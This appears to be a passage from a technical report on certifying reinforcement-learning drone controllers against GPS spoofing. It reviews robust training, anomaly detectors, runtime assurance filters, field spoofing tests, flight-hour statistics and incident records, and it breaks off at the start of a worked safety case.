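Q is the largest long-run reward or penalty, and B measures how much the policy's command probabilities differ between the true and false pictures. γ, which was 0.99, sets how much later rewards count. For a given B, doubling R doubles the limit, so performance degrades at most linearly in R.

At R = 0.35, the limit is about 35 × Q × √(2B). Two totals between −Q and Q can never differ by more than 2Q, so the limit is informative only if B is below about 0.0017. At that value, a policy that brakes half the time on the true picture could brake at most about 53% of the time on the false one. The limit also applies to reward, which includes penalties for changing speed, and not to the collision rate.

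In simulation, the ordinary policy had almost no near collisions until R reached about 25%. Extra training raised this threshold to about 35% for the robust policy. The difference between the policies was larger under heavy corruption. At R = 95%, the ordinary policy had about 18 near collisions per episode and the robust one about 5.

The simulator decides independently each second whether to corrupt the data the policy receives, so at R = 35% the chance of ten consecutive false seconds is about 1 in 36,000. Between false readings, the policy receives accurate data and can correct its mistakes. A spoofer who has captured the receiver falsifies every reading, usually in a consistent direction, so a certifier should not treat 35% as a tolerance to spoofing. Zongo and colleagues say their model does not cover such an attack, and they expect the advantage of robust training to shrink as attacks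 become more persistent.

The penalty for inconsistent commands also suits these drones better than it would the parcel drone, because braking is often sensible whether crossing traffic is 100 m or 160 m away. In the parcel drone's collision, the true and apparent traffic were on opposite sides, so training for consistency could help only if the policy had another response, such as braking or climbing.

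### A curriculum of stronger errors

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, which first appeared in 2025, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo tried to develop a policy that would withstand attacks not used in its training. They started with a policy trained against an adversary that interfered with its commands, then exposed it to false observations that grew stronger in 13 small stages.

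At each stage, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo compared the critic's temporal-difference errors with those from the stage before. A temporal-difference error is the difference between the critic's forecast and its updated forecast one step later, once the next reward is known. Training kept the two sets of errors similar so that the critic did not lose what it had learned earlier. The researchers proved that the loss of reward under a new attack is limited if the attack produces errors similar to those of the final stage. A manufacturer can check that condition only for attacks it has thought to simulate.

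In tests with a constant false offset, the policy reached its destination in 99–100% of flights, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robust methods. A policy with no robust training did better than several of the robust ones, so robustness to the errors used in training may not carry over to GPS spoofing at all.

Success here meant reaching the destination within 500 steps, and Panda, Perrusquía and Guo caution against treating it as a measure of collision avoidance. In a smaller comparison with eight moving obstacles, they counted conflicts and found that the curriculum reduced them. However, the false offset in that comparison was only 0.05 units, while the drone's protective radius was 1.5 units. They also used the comparison to choose among three saved versions of the policy, so the constant offset was not a wholly unseen test condition.

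A second attack gradually shifted the drone's apparent position away from the nearest obstacle by up to 8 m, so that the obstacle seemed farther away. Most of the policies still reached their destinations. The curriculum policy needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative and had the smallest gap between apparent and true clearance. Part of this advantage may arise because the attack only starts near an obstacle, so a policy that stays farther away receives less false data.

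### Detecting a drift from the critic's forecasts

The critic can also work as a detector in flight, because it needs only the policy's inputs and command. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* describes a detector that checks for a sudden change in the critic's forecasts.

The detector keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of readings since the pattern of forecasts last changed. When a new forecast arrives, the software calculates how well each run length would have predicted it and updates the probabilities. In normal flight, long runs predict well. If the forecasts drop and stay low, runs that began a few readings ago soon predict better than long ones, because their averages contain only the low values. The detector raises an alarm when the most probable run is short.

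Panda and Guo trained a policy over 200 simulated flights. The spoofer started 100 seconds into a test flight and moved the reported position towards a fixed point over 50 steps. In normal flights the forecasts rose towards zero as the drone approached its goal, but in spoofed flights they stayed low. The detector's accuracy was close to perfect over 20 test flights. A recurrent network gave more false alarms, while a simpler change detector and a check on the signal missed many attacks.

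Twenty flights are too few for an approval. Even if the detector had caught an attack on every flight, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its detection rate is at least about 86%. Estimating the false alarm rate requires even more data. A detector that checks once a second makes 1,200 decisions in the parcel drone's 20-minute flight, and if each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 70% of flights would have at least one.

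The attack was also easier to notice than its name suggests. After the 50 steps, the reported position stays at the fixed point however the drone moves, so comparing it with accelerometer readings should expose the attack. The parcel drone's collision would be much harder to detect this way, because the critic's forecast shows nothing unusual when the picture it receives is ordinary.

### Monitor, switch and backup

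Runtime assurance surrounds the learned controller with simpler, trusted software that takes over when a detector raises an alarm. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple, reliable controller protects a complicated, high-performance one. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes runtime assurance as the most likely way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

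The main standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which engineers call F3269. ASTM is an industry standards body, and it still lists the 2021 edition as active. The standard describes four trusted parts:

1. An input manager checks the incoming data.
2. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, the learned controller or both, and decides when to intervene.
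3. A switch passes on the command of either the learned controller or the backup.
4. A recovery function, the backup, keeps the aircraft within its safe limits.

The monitor must intervene early enough for the backup to work. If the parcel drone flies at 15 m/s straight towards the edge of its permitted corridor and the backup brakes at 3 m/s², the drone needs 37.5 m to stop. If the monitor and switch take half a second, the drone covers another 7.5 m, so the monitor must intervene at least 45 m from the edge. If it intervenes at 45 m according to GPS, but GPS places the drone 30 m farther inside the corridor than it really is, the drone stops 30 m outside.

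F3269 also requires the designer to work out the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. The aircraft may not rely on the system outside those conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include engineers from the FAA and Boeing, add that the trusted parts need the assurance level of the function they protect, which would be level A for keeping the parcel drone away from helicopters. In return, the manufacturer could retrain the network after approval with few changes to the certified parts.

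The backup may contain a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a design in which the network only proposes escape paths, and trusted software checks each one before the aircraft relies on it. If the network fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. This lets the aircraft use an unproven network, but the check starts from the aircraft's estimated position, which may be wrong.

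### When the backup also needs GPS

ASTM allows the backup to use only "assured" data, meaning data backed by sufficient evidence, but the input manager can accept unassured data, check it and pass it on as assured. It checks that each value is in a sensible range and that independent measurements agree. A forged position has sensible coordinates, and comparing it with the inertial measurements amounts to the innovation test, which stealthy spoofing passes by definition. The monitor and the backup then receive the false position as assured data.

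The parcel drone's usual backup is to fly home by GPS, so during spoofing it would fly to the wrong place. The coverage rule handles this better than the rule on assured data, because a backup that needs accurate GPS has no coverage during spoofing, and an honest designer has to add one that works without it.

Descending immediately is the simplest choice. The drone can stay level using its gyroscopes and judge its height with a barometer, but it cannot hold its position over the ground. A descent from 100 m at 3 m/s takes about 33 seconds, during which a 5 m/s wind could carry the drone about 170 m. That much drift may be acceptable over farmland but not beside a motorway.

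The drone can also fly on inertial measurements for a short time. An accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a position error of 10 m after 20 seconds, during which the drone covers 300 m. Wan, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment*, call the period in which the error stays tolerable the escape time. Their controller estimates the spoofer's position and tries to fly the drone out of range before the escape time ends.

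The escape time depends on how accurate the position estimate was when the drone stopped using GPS. If the spoofer had already moved the estimate by 30 m, inertial navigation would start with that error and add its own. A slow detector therefore makes inertial navigation start from a worse position, even if it eventually catches every attack.

A backup can also prevent a crash without keeping the flight safe. *SpecGuard* (2024) describes a test in which a drone flew in a circle at a height of 30 m, and spoofing began after 10 seconds. An earlier recovery method kept the drone from crashing but let it break the limits of its mission. For a delivery drone, those limits could include the edge of an airport.

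Some newer designs keep suspect data out of the trusted parts. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a no-fly-zone monitor whose estimator uses only trusted sensors. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes a filter that accounts for every state consistent with the sensor readings when some sensors may be under attack. Both depend on sensors that the attacker cannot reach, and the parcel drone has no such sensor for horizontal position.

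### Correcting the command or correcting the picture

A filter can also run continuously alongside the learned policy. Zongo and Wei compared two kinds in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. They used the same kind of traffic as the training study, with about 65 drones per episode and 100 episodes per setting. The policy had been trained only on accurate data.

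In this study R is the intensity of the corruption, not its probability. At R = 0.5 every picture is false, and each position can be wrong by up to 30 m along each axis, rising to 60 m at R = 1. The simulated adversary chooses errors that hide danger by making drones appear further apart than they are. A spoofer using radio signals would have to give neighbouring drones different errors to do this, because, as Park and Yoo showed, a common shift leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

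Both filters first assume a maximum error and shift the positions of each pair of drones towards each other by that amount. With an assumed intensity of 0.7, each drone's position shifts 42 m along each axis, so traffic reported 180 m straight ahead is treated as 96 m ahead.

The action filter checks the policy's command without changing the policy's inputs. Using a worst-case estimate of the situation, it predicts the next second under each of the three possible commands and tests each prediction with a barrier function. If the policy's command fails the test, the filter substitutes the closest command that passes. The observation filter instead gives the worst-case estimate to the policy and carries out whatever the policy commands.

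The action filter made no measurable difference to the number of near mid-air collisions. The observation filter, at an assumed intensity of 0.7, made a large one:

| Intensity of GPS corruption | Near collisions per episode, no filter | Near collisions per episode, observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GPS intact) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
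| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean over all the levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the barrier rule's short time horizon. The policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds, but the rule accounts for only the next second and can interrupt a sequence that would have worked. Consistent with this explanation, the action filter intervened more aggressively and did worse than no filter when they gave closing speed the greatest weight in the barrier function. It did better at the lowest weight, so careful tuning might recover some benefit.

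The experiment also tests action filters under difficult conditions. Zongo and Wei wrote the barrier function by hand and added it after training, and the filter could choose among only three commands. They note that other researchers have had better results by training the barrier function and the policy together.

The increase from 0.02 to 0.08 with intact GPS (2 and 8 near collisions in 100 episodes each) deserves more attention than the paper gives it. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. But an increase is plausible, because a policy that always receives pessimistic information will brake when it should not. An even more pessimistic setting also did worse than no filter with intact GPS.

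If the increase is real, a manufacturer should not leave the filter on permanently. On average, the filter prevents about 0.22 near collisions per corrupted episode and adds 0.06 per intact one, so it reduces the total only if GPS is corrupted in more than about a fifth of episodes. Ordinary signal reflections may corrupt GPS that often among tall buildings. Elsewhere, the manufacturer would want to switch the filter on only when a detector finds signs of corruption, but a stealthy spoofer would try to avoid triggering the detector.

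Without filtering, the number of near collisions depends heavily on the threat model. The policy had 0.67 near collisions per episode at full intensity, while in the training study an ordinary policy in similar traffic had about 18 per episode when the adversary replaced 95% of the pictures. Both papers call their measure of corruption R and allow position errors of up to 60 m, but a certifier could not use one result to predict the other.

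### What the action filter's guarantee assumes

Zongo and Wei argue that the action filter may still be the better choice where a regulator requires proof. A barrier condition keeps an aircraft in its safe set whatever the policy commands, while the observation filter's effectiveness depends on how the policy responds. This is an advantage for the action filter, but the guarantee holds only under certain conditions.

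The first is a safe start. In one dimension, the barrier function is

h = gap² − 100² − weight × gap × closing speed

and h must be zero or more at the beginning. With the weight at its usual 5 seconds and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the gap must be at least 162 m. The filter also subtracts up to 84 m for position errors, so the drones must appear to be at least 246 m apart. If they start closer, the rule requires only that h improve by a fifth each second, which may not be fast enough.

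The error must also stay within the assumed limit, which is 42 m along each axis at the 0.7 setting. The patient spoofer in the idealised estimator example could exceed that limit in about six minutes. The observation filter still worked fairly well when the errors reached 60 m, but this result was measured rather than proved.

The filter also needs a correct traffic model. For each command, it predicts the drone's own change of speed and assumes that the other drone keeps its speed for the next second, but in the simulation the other drone runs the same policy and may accelerate during that second. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) states more generally that such filters are robust when they have the full state and a correct model.

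Both filters also assume accurate headings. Zongo and Wei reason that headings come from magnetometers and inertial sensors, which GPS spoofing does not affect. They admit that an attacker who could falsify headings might defeat the filter by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing. GPS spoofing alone could do this if neighbouring aircraft broadcast a direction of travel calculated from GPS velocity.

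The simulations suggest that at least one of these conditions failed. At the most cautious setting, the assumed error was at least as large as every error in the test, and the filter almost always found a command that satisfied its rule. There should have been no near collisions if all the conditions had held, but the number was statistically indistinguishable from the number without a filter. An unsafe start is a likely cause, because this setting subtracts up to 120 m from each gap, which puts many ordinary encounters outside the safe set.

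The worst-case calculation also needs checking, because the printed formula moves two drones past each other if they appear less than 84 m apart along an axis. Traffic reported 10 m ahead ends up 74 m behind, so a pair that is closing can appear to be separating. The software may handle this case correctly, but a proof of the action filter would have to cover what the software does. The observation filter uses the same worst-case calculation.

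### The two filters before a certifier

An applicant with an action filter could present a short piece of conventional code, develop it to a high assurance level and prove its rule only once, since retraining the policy would not affect the proof. The design fits F3269, whose second edition allows filters as well as switches. The certifier would ask for evidence that each condition holds in service, and the evidence for the starting distance and the error limit has to come from elsewhere. The filter did not reduce near collisions in the present results, so the certifier would also have good reason to ask what it contributes.

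The case for an observation filter depends on measured performance. Its code is just as simple, but the network still issues the final command, so the filter does not bound the aircraft's behaviour as F3269 requires. The policy must also respond sensibly to observations that show more dangerous situations than it usually met in training. Retraining could change these responses, so the applicant would have to repeat the trials after each retraining.

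Those trials would have to be much larger. If each drone flies its whole route at its cruising speed of 20 metres per second, 100 episodes amount to about 900 flight hours. At an intensity of 0.5, there was one near collision in that time, so the true rate could be as high as one in 190 hours at 95% confidence. A manufacturer could easily simulate a thousand times as many hours, but the results would still apply only to the errors and traffic in the simulator.

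The evidence of a benefit is stronger for the observation filter. A certifier could reasonably treat it as a design improvement and give it credit against the errors tested, without accepting it as the barrier against a catastrophic collision. The certifier should give no credit for the action filter's guarantee until the applicant has shown that the guarantee's conditions hold. An applicant might also combine the two, with the observation filter feeding the policy and the action filter intervening only at the last moment, but Zongo and Wei did not test this.

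Neither result transfers directly to the parcel drone, which avoids traffic by moving sideways rather than changing speed. A more pessimistic distance does not correct an error about which side the traffic is on. The manufacturer could train the policy to climb or descend when the drone's horizontal position is in doubt, because a barometer measures height without satellites. The manufacturer would then also have to check that nearby aircraft report a height that does not come from GPS.

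## Evidence from tests on real aircraft, flight hours and incident records

Changing height may not be a safe fallback for a drone whose horizontal position is in doubt. In a 2012 field test, a drone took its height from an altimeter, not GPS. The spoofer still forced it downwards, because the drone's state estimator used GPS vertical velocity to predict the next height. Panda's simulator could not have reproduced this, since its estimator uses GNSS positions but not GNSS velocities. Real aircraft are expensive to test and easy to break, but testing them can reveal effects that nobody thought to include in a simulator.

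### Two experiments in taking over a drone

The 2012 test took place on 19 June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, during an exercise run by the US Department of Homeland Security. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe how their University of Texas laboratory used its own spoofer against its own drone, a Hornet Mini helicopter about 1.5 m long and weighing about 4.5 kg. The drone's estimator combined GPS with inexpensive inertial sensors, a magnetometer and an altimeter. The laboratory's *RNL GPS Spoofing Retrospective* (2026) gives the drone's price as $80,000.

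The Hornet Mini hovered automatically about 18 m above the ground, 620 m from the transmitter. The false signals captured its receiver and made it appear to be drifting, so the autopilot flew the opposite way. The team achieved short-term control in all three dimensions, with a safety pilot ready to take over. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), the fuller academic account, reports "rudimentary control" of a rotorcraft in a field test that ended in unrecoverable navigation errors and a crash.

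The sources differ slightly on how well defended the drone was. Shepard and colleagues write that it flew in its stock configuration. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), the drone's GPS-denied mode was off, and the test showed that a takeover was feasible against "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". The test is therefore good evidence that an ordinary estimator follows a false position, but it does not show how well the manufacturer's fallback would have worked.

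Precise control was difficult because the spoofer's operator had to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and anticipate the autopilot's reactions. Causing a crash was much easier. Certifiers should worry more about crashes, since a drone out of control over a suburb can kill someone even if the attacker cannot steer it.

Shepard and colleagues also proposed a certification test for non-recreational civil unmanned aircraft above 18 pounds (8.2 kg), whose navigation systems would have to withstand or detect four standard attacks recreated in a laboratory. No current rule requires such a test for small drones. The proposed weight limit was an odd choice because it would have exempted the Hornet Mini itself, and it would also exempt Wing's Hummingbird.

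Ten years later, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, repeated the spoofing test on popular commercial drones from DJI and Autel. They transmitted false GPS signals inside a controlled chamber to learn how the drones' software, cameras and other navigation aids would affect the result. The drones were still vulnerable, but a complete takeover again required carefully adjusting the signals in real time.

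Neither experiment is reported to have used a learned controller. The results probably apply to the parcel drone's state estimator, which works in much the same way whichever controller uses its estimates, but they don't show how a learned controller would respond to the false estimate.

### Where a manufacturer may send a false signal

A manufacturer cannot repeat the White Sands test without authorisation. The United States and most other countries forbid unauthorised transmissions that interfere with satellite navigation, because the signal would also reach nearby aircraft, ships and telephone masts. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) argues that these restrictions cause a shortage of field data, which holds back the development of resilient receivers.

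Several kinds of test remain, and they differ in how much of the real chain they include:

| Test | Real parts it exercises | What it leaves out | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| False values inserted in software | Estimator, policy and, if the drone flies, airframe | Antenna, receiver and any warning in the signal itself | None |
| Signal simulator connected by cable | Receiver, estimator and policy | Antenna and free flight | None, apart from leakage |
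| Shielded chamber | Antenna, receiver, estimator and policy | Long flights, wind and distant transmitters | Contained by the walls |
| Authorised open range | The whole aircraft in flight | City streets, dense traffic and a free choice of date | Only with official permission |

Engineers rely mostly on the cabled simulator because they can repeat the same false trajectory exactly and compare two versions of a policy. But a drone on a bench is motionless, so its accelerometers measure no movement while the GPS simulator reports a flight at 15 metres per second. The innovation test may then reject signals that it would have accepted in the air. To prevent this, engineers have to give the autopilot simulated inertial measurements that match the simulated flight, so the quality of the test depends partly on that simulation.

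A chamber test includes the antenna but restricts the drone's movement. False signals that would push the parcel drone 30 m sideways would drive it into the wall long before the end of the manoeuvre. Testers can restrain the drone and record its commands, which shows what the policy would do but not where the drone would end up.

*Legal Over-the-Air GPS Spoofing*, from the American engineering laboratory Southwest Research Institute, describes equipment that confines a false GPS signal to the ground vehicle under test, so the vehicle can receive the signal while moving. The equipment shifted the vehicle's apparent location by up to about ten metres at a time, and the vehicle immediately steered to compensate. A small drone would have to carry any such equipment, and the added weight would change how it flies.

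Inserting the false values in software is the cheapest method and the most common in research. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) gives the usual reasons: national regulations prohibit spoofing experiments with real signals, and precise signal generators are costly. Its experiment sent false position reports over a data link to a Pixhawk, a common flight-control computer, to study whether the PX4 autopilot's consistency checks would catch them. This ran the real estimator code on real hardware, but it did not involve the GPS receiver, and the autopilot was conventional rather than learned.

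### A week of legal interference in Norway

The best-known open range operates for one week each September at Bleik, a village on the Norwegian island of Andøya, during an event called Jammertest. The Norwegian authorities' paper *Jammertest* (2026) describes it as the largest open test of its kind. According to GPS World, mountains to the east contain the signals, and there is only open sea to the west. Seven public authorities coordinated the 2025 event, which drew 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) in *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*. Participants brought drones, helicopters, cars and ships. ESA's article on the 2026 event, *Jammertest* (2026), reports hundreds of jamming and spoofing attacks during the week.

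*Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026) catalogues runs with several transmitters at once, runs that mix rebroadcast and forged signals, and runs that deliberately vary the power. The Jammertest organisers know the position, power and waveform of every transmitter. *Low-Complexity Direct Geolocation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers from Low Earth Orbit* (2026) describes this as the main value of the exercise, because most interference elsewhere is illegal or military and comes with no reliable record of the transmissions.

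Most published results concern receivers rather than aircraft. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* reports that spoofing at the 2024 event made one receiver's computed time and position jump simultaneously. An autopilot could detect such a jump with a clock or an innovation test. The experiment confirms that live spoofing works, but it does not show how the parcel drone would handle a slow drift.

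*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) is a better model for a manufacturer. The researchers set their detector's thresholds using only data from Stanford University, then tried it on two days of signals from Jammertest 2024 with the same inexpensive receiver and antenna, so they could not tune the detector to the test. The spoofing day consisted of meaconing, the rebroadcasting of genuine signals, so the trial supports claims only about that kind of spoofing.

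Evidence from aircraft in flight is thinner. TechSpot reports that a crewed helicopter received false GPS tracks for 40 minutes during the 2026 event. Unlike the parcel drone, the helicopter had pilots who could look outside. Defense Advancement reports a claim by UAV Navigation, a Spanish autopilot maker, that one of its unmanned aircraft used a visual navigation system to help it continue its mission through every jamming and spoofing scenario it met in 2025. The claim may well be true, and it fits the view that a position source other than satellites is the strongest defence. But a certifier could give it almost no credit without knowing the number of flights, the size of the false shift or how far the aircraft strayed. Neither account mentions a learned controller.

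### Learned controllers outside the simulator

Trained networks have flown real drones. Eschmann and colleagues flew theirs on ten quadrotors, and *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that chased a simulated target with a real quadcopter in a room measuring 8 by 8 by 5 m. The quadcopter's real and simulated positions differed by about 9 mm horizontally when compared at steps of 0.01 seconds. This is encouraging evidence that a simulator can reproduce how a small drone moves. However, the policy received its position from wall-mounted cameras 200 times a second, so these flights did not test the effect of GPS errors.

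*SpecGuard* still describes the closest physical test to the parcel drone's problem. It uses a learned policy as a backup controller. When a detector reports an attack, the software isolates the suspect sensor, reconstructs the drone's position and motion from the other sensors, and switches control to the policy, which was trained to stay within limits such as a geofence and a minimum height. The researchers installed the system on a Tarot 650, a commercial drone with a Pixhawk computer, and inserted false sensor values in the flight software.

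In one of the flights, the drone climbed to 10 m and began flying a rectangular path. A gradual GPS attack began after 8 seconds. Without the learned policy, the drone drifted off its path and then, at 12 seconds, swerved down and to the left, crossing its boundary and dropping below its minimum height. With the policy, it stayed near 10 m and within all its limits.

The drone flew 20 missions of one to three minutes each, half with sudden attacks and half with gradual ones. It completed 18 of them (90%) and never crashed. That success rate is close to the 92% in simulation, but with only 20 flights the true rate could be anything from about 68% to 99%. Probably only some of the 20 attacks were on GPS. The design also works only if a detector raises the alarm.

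The arrangement is also the reverse of the parcel drone's, in which the learned policy is in charge from the start. *ARMOR* (2025) is closer to the parcel drone because it trains a main controller, which infers from recent sensor history whether something is tampering with its data. In simulation, the controller reached its goal without crashing in 87% of runs under GPS drifts of 1 to 20 m, and in 81% when the false values built up slowly. The paper leaves real aircraft to future work. Panda, and Park and Yoo, also tested only in simulation. No published trial appears to have flown a learned controller against false satellite signals sent by radio.

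### How many hours without a failure are enough

Flight hours are the evidence that operators have most of, and the FAA's durability and reliability testing relies on them. The rule of three gives their value, by the same reasoning that limits a policy's failure rate after a run of clean test encounters. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of flying n hours without one is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So after n hours without a failure:

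95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

The parcel drone's operator needs about 30,000 flight hours without a loss of control to show that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours, as SAIL IV requires. At 20 minutes per delivery, that is 90,000 deliveries. A single drone flying five hours a day would take 16 years, and a fleet of 100 would take two months. One loss of control would raise the requirement to about 47,000 hours, and two would raise it to about 63,000. Nobody tries to demonstrate the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours by flying, because it would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

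For an established delivery company, 30,000 hours is achievable, and it would be excellent evidence about motors, batteries, wind and the policy's ordinary behaviour. It would be almost worthless as evidence about spoofing. The overall failure rate is a mixture:

overall rate = (1 − s) × rate with honest GPS + s × rate under spoofing

Here s is the share of flight hours in which somebody is spoofing the drone. If s was zero during the trial, the second rate did not affect the results and could have any value. Suppose that 3 of the 30,000 hours included spoofing, without the drone losing control. The rule of three then applies to those 3 hours alone, and gives an upper bound of one failure per hour under spoofing. If the company later expands to a region where spoofing affects 1% of flight hours, its records can only support a claim of less than one loss of control per 100 hours, which is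 a hundred times worse than the SAIL IV rate.

Flight hours without spoofing are the right data for measuring one aspect of a spoofing detector's performance, its false alarm rate, because every alarm in those hours is false. A manufacturer with 30,000 such hours could show that its detector will rarely ground the fleet unnecessarily.

Flying the test hours with spoofing switched on would help, but the rule of three would still be unreliable because it treats the test as a random sample of the conditions in service, and an attacker can choose when to strike. Suppose a false shift causes a collision only if it takes effect during the ten seconds in which the parcel drone passes other traffic, which is 1/120 of a 20-minute flight. If testers start the spoofing at a random moment in each flight, there is a 43% chance that all 100 flights in a test will miss those ten seconds. An attacker who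 can see both aircraft would hit them nearly every time.

The flights may not be independent. If one transmitter beside the route interferes with GPS during all 50 deliveries in an afternoon, their success shows only that the drone tolerated one attack.

Testers can address the timing problem by targeting the worst moments, as an adversarial search does. They can then no longer make the statistical claim, but the trade-off is worthwhile for a threat that has no natural rate.

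### What the airliner counts measure

Most data on how often interference happens come from airliners. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and other flight staff, reported in September 2024 that GPS spoofing had grown from about 300 flights a day that January to about 1,500 a day in August. Between 15 July and 15 August 2024, spoofing affected about 41,000 flights, slightly more than 1% of the world's airline traffic. The affected flights were concentrated around conflict zones such as the eastern Mediterranean and the Black Sea.

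The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, found that losses of GPS signal, which point to jamming rather than spoofing, rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Sweden's transport agency had received 733 reports of interference by late August 2025, compared with 55 in the whole of 2023. However, crews' reports do not always distinguish jamming from spoofing, and some of the rise may come from crews reporting more diligently. These figures are one to two years old, but nothing in EASA's safety bulletin of July 2026 suggests that the problem has eased.

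Analysts find most spoofing in the positions that airliners broadcast. Obvious signs include a track that jumps to an airport 200 km away, or a dozen aircraft reporting the same impossible position. A shift of 30 m, which was enough to cause the parcel drone's collision, would look like ordinary error. The counts therefore show that crude spoofing is common in some regions, but they provide almost no evidence about whether stealthy spoofing happens at all.

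They also measure exposure at airliner height rather than drone height. Radio signals at these frequencies travel roughly in straight lines, so the horizon limits their range. An airliner at 11,000 m can receive signals from a transmitter on a 10 m mast up to about 445 km away, while a drone at 100 m can receive them from only about 54 km, or less if hills or buildings block the signal. Airliner records may therefore overstate the danger that a distant military transmitter poses to a drone in the same map square. They may also miss a weak device in a parked car, which could disrupt every drone on the street without affecting an airliner overhead.

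Wasenius (2026), in *Falske signaler truer norske systemer*, reports that GPS interference from Russian territory has also stopped work closer to the ground, namely mapping in Finnmark, in the far north of Norway. An operator planning deliveries there would do better to measure interference with rooftop receivers along the route for a few months than to rely on airline statistics.

### Drones in the incident records

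For drones, the public record is a handful of cases, and their causes are often in dispute:

| Case | Suspected or known cause | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| US surveillance drone captured by Iran, 2011 | Spoofing, after jamming of its radio links | An Iranian engineer's claim |
| Camcopter S-100 helicopter, Incheon, South Korea, 2012 | Jamming from North Korea | Suspected |
| 46 display drones, Hong Kong harbour, 2018 | Jamming | Blamed by the organisers |
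| DJI M600 Pro, Wallsend, England, 2019 | A GPS and compass error, with no attacker | Official investigation |

Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the American drone should have been using encrypted military signals. The Incheon crash, which killed an engineer, is the most serious civilian-type accident linked to GPS interference. Even in that crash, jamming may have been only the first step, followed by a poor response to the loss of GPS. In the Wallsend accident, the drone dropped out of its automatic mode, drifted with the wind and hit the roof of a house. Nobody had attacked it, but the accident shows what can happen when a drone loses its position and nobody takes over in time.

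The numbers are far larger in war. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and named Russian electronic warfare as a major reason. The estimate does not separate losses to jamming, spoofing and gunfire, and delivery companies will not face military attack. But it does show that a determined attacker can use interference to bring down small drones in great numbers. Sharifi and colleagues also cite demonstrations in which modest interference forced commercial multicopters into their emergency modes.

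The table contains no confirmed case of a civilian drone crashing because of hostile spoofing, but this is only weak evidence that such crashes are rare. After a spoofed flight, the drone's log shows it where it was meant to be, so an operator may attribute the loss to a "flyaway". The total number of hours flown by small drones is also unknown, so even a complete list of accidents would not give an accident rate per flight hour.

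Operators could easily improve the record by storing the raw satellite measurements and the navigation filter's innovations during every flight, as well as the final position estimate. If the last logged position is 300 m from the wreckage and the log shows steady GPS, an investigator has good reason to suspect spoofing, but would need all three kinds of data to test that suspicion.

### What a few real flights can settle

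Real flights under spoofing will remain scarce. A few can expose a disastrous controller, but they are weak evidence that a controller is good. If a real drone failed 70% of its flights under attack, as Panda's simulated one did, it would have less than a 3% chance of surviving three in a row. Ten clean flights under the same attack would still allow a failure rate of up to 26%, and showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 clean flights. At 20 minutes each, that is 100 hours of authorised spoofing, far more than one team could expect from a week at Bleik.

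A manufacturer learns more from a test flight by comparing it with a prediction than by counting it as a pass or a failure. Suppose the simulator predicts that a false signal will carry the parcel drone 30 m west in three minutes, and that the policy will turn east at a particular moment. One flight on an open range then yields thousands of measurements of position, innovation and command to compare with the prediction. If they agree, the manufacturer has some reason to trust the simulator's other results for the same kind of attack. If they disagree, for example because the receiver drops the false signal halfway or GPS velocity affects the height estimate as it did at White Sands, the simulator needs correcting before anyone relies on its collision rates.

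For conventional autopilots, researchers could build such a comparison from experiments like those in Texas and in Sathaye and colleagues' chamber. For learned controllers, the published material consists of *SpecGuard*'s 20 short missions, which total at most an hour of flying. Those missions used a backup policy, and their false values never passed through an antenna.

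## A worked evidence package for a delivery drone

The published proofs, simulations and flights concern many different aircraft, but a certifier has to decide whether to approve one. Engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that gives a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a stated use in a stated environment. The following safety case for the parcel drone is an illustration that no regulator has adopted, and its pass criteria are proposals.

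### Safety cases and AMLAS-RL

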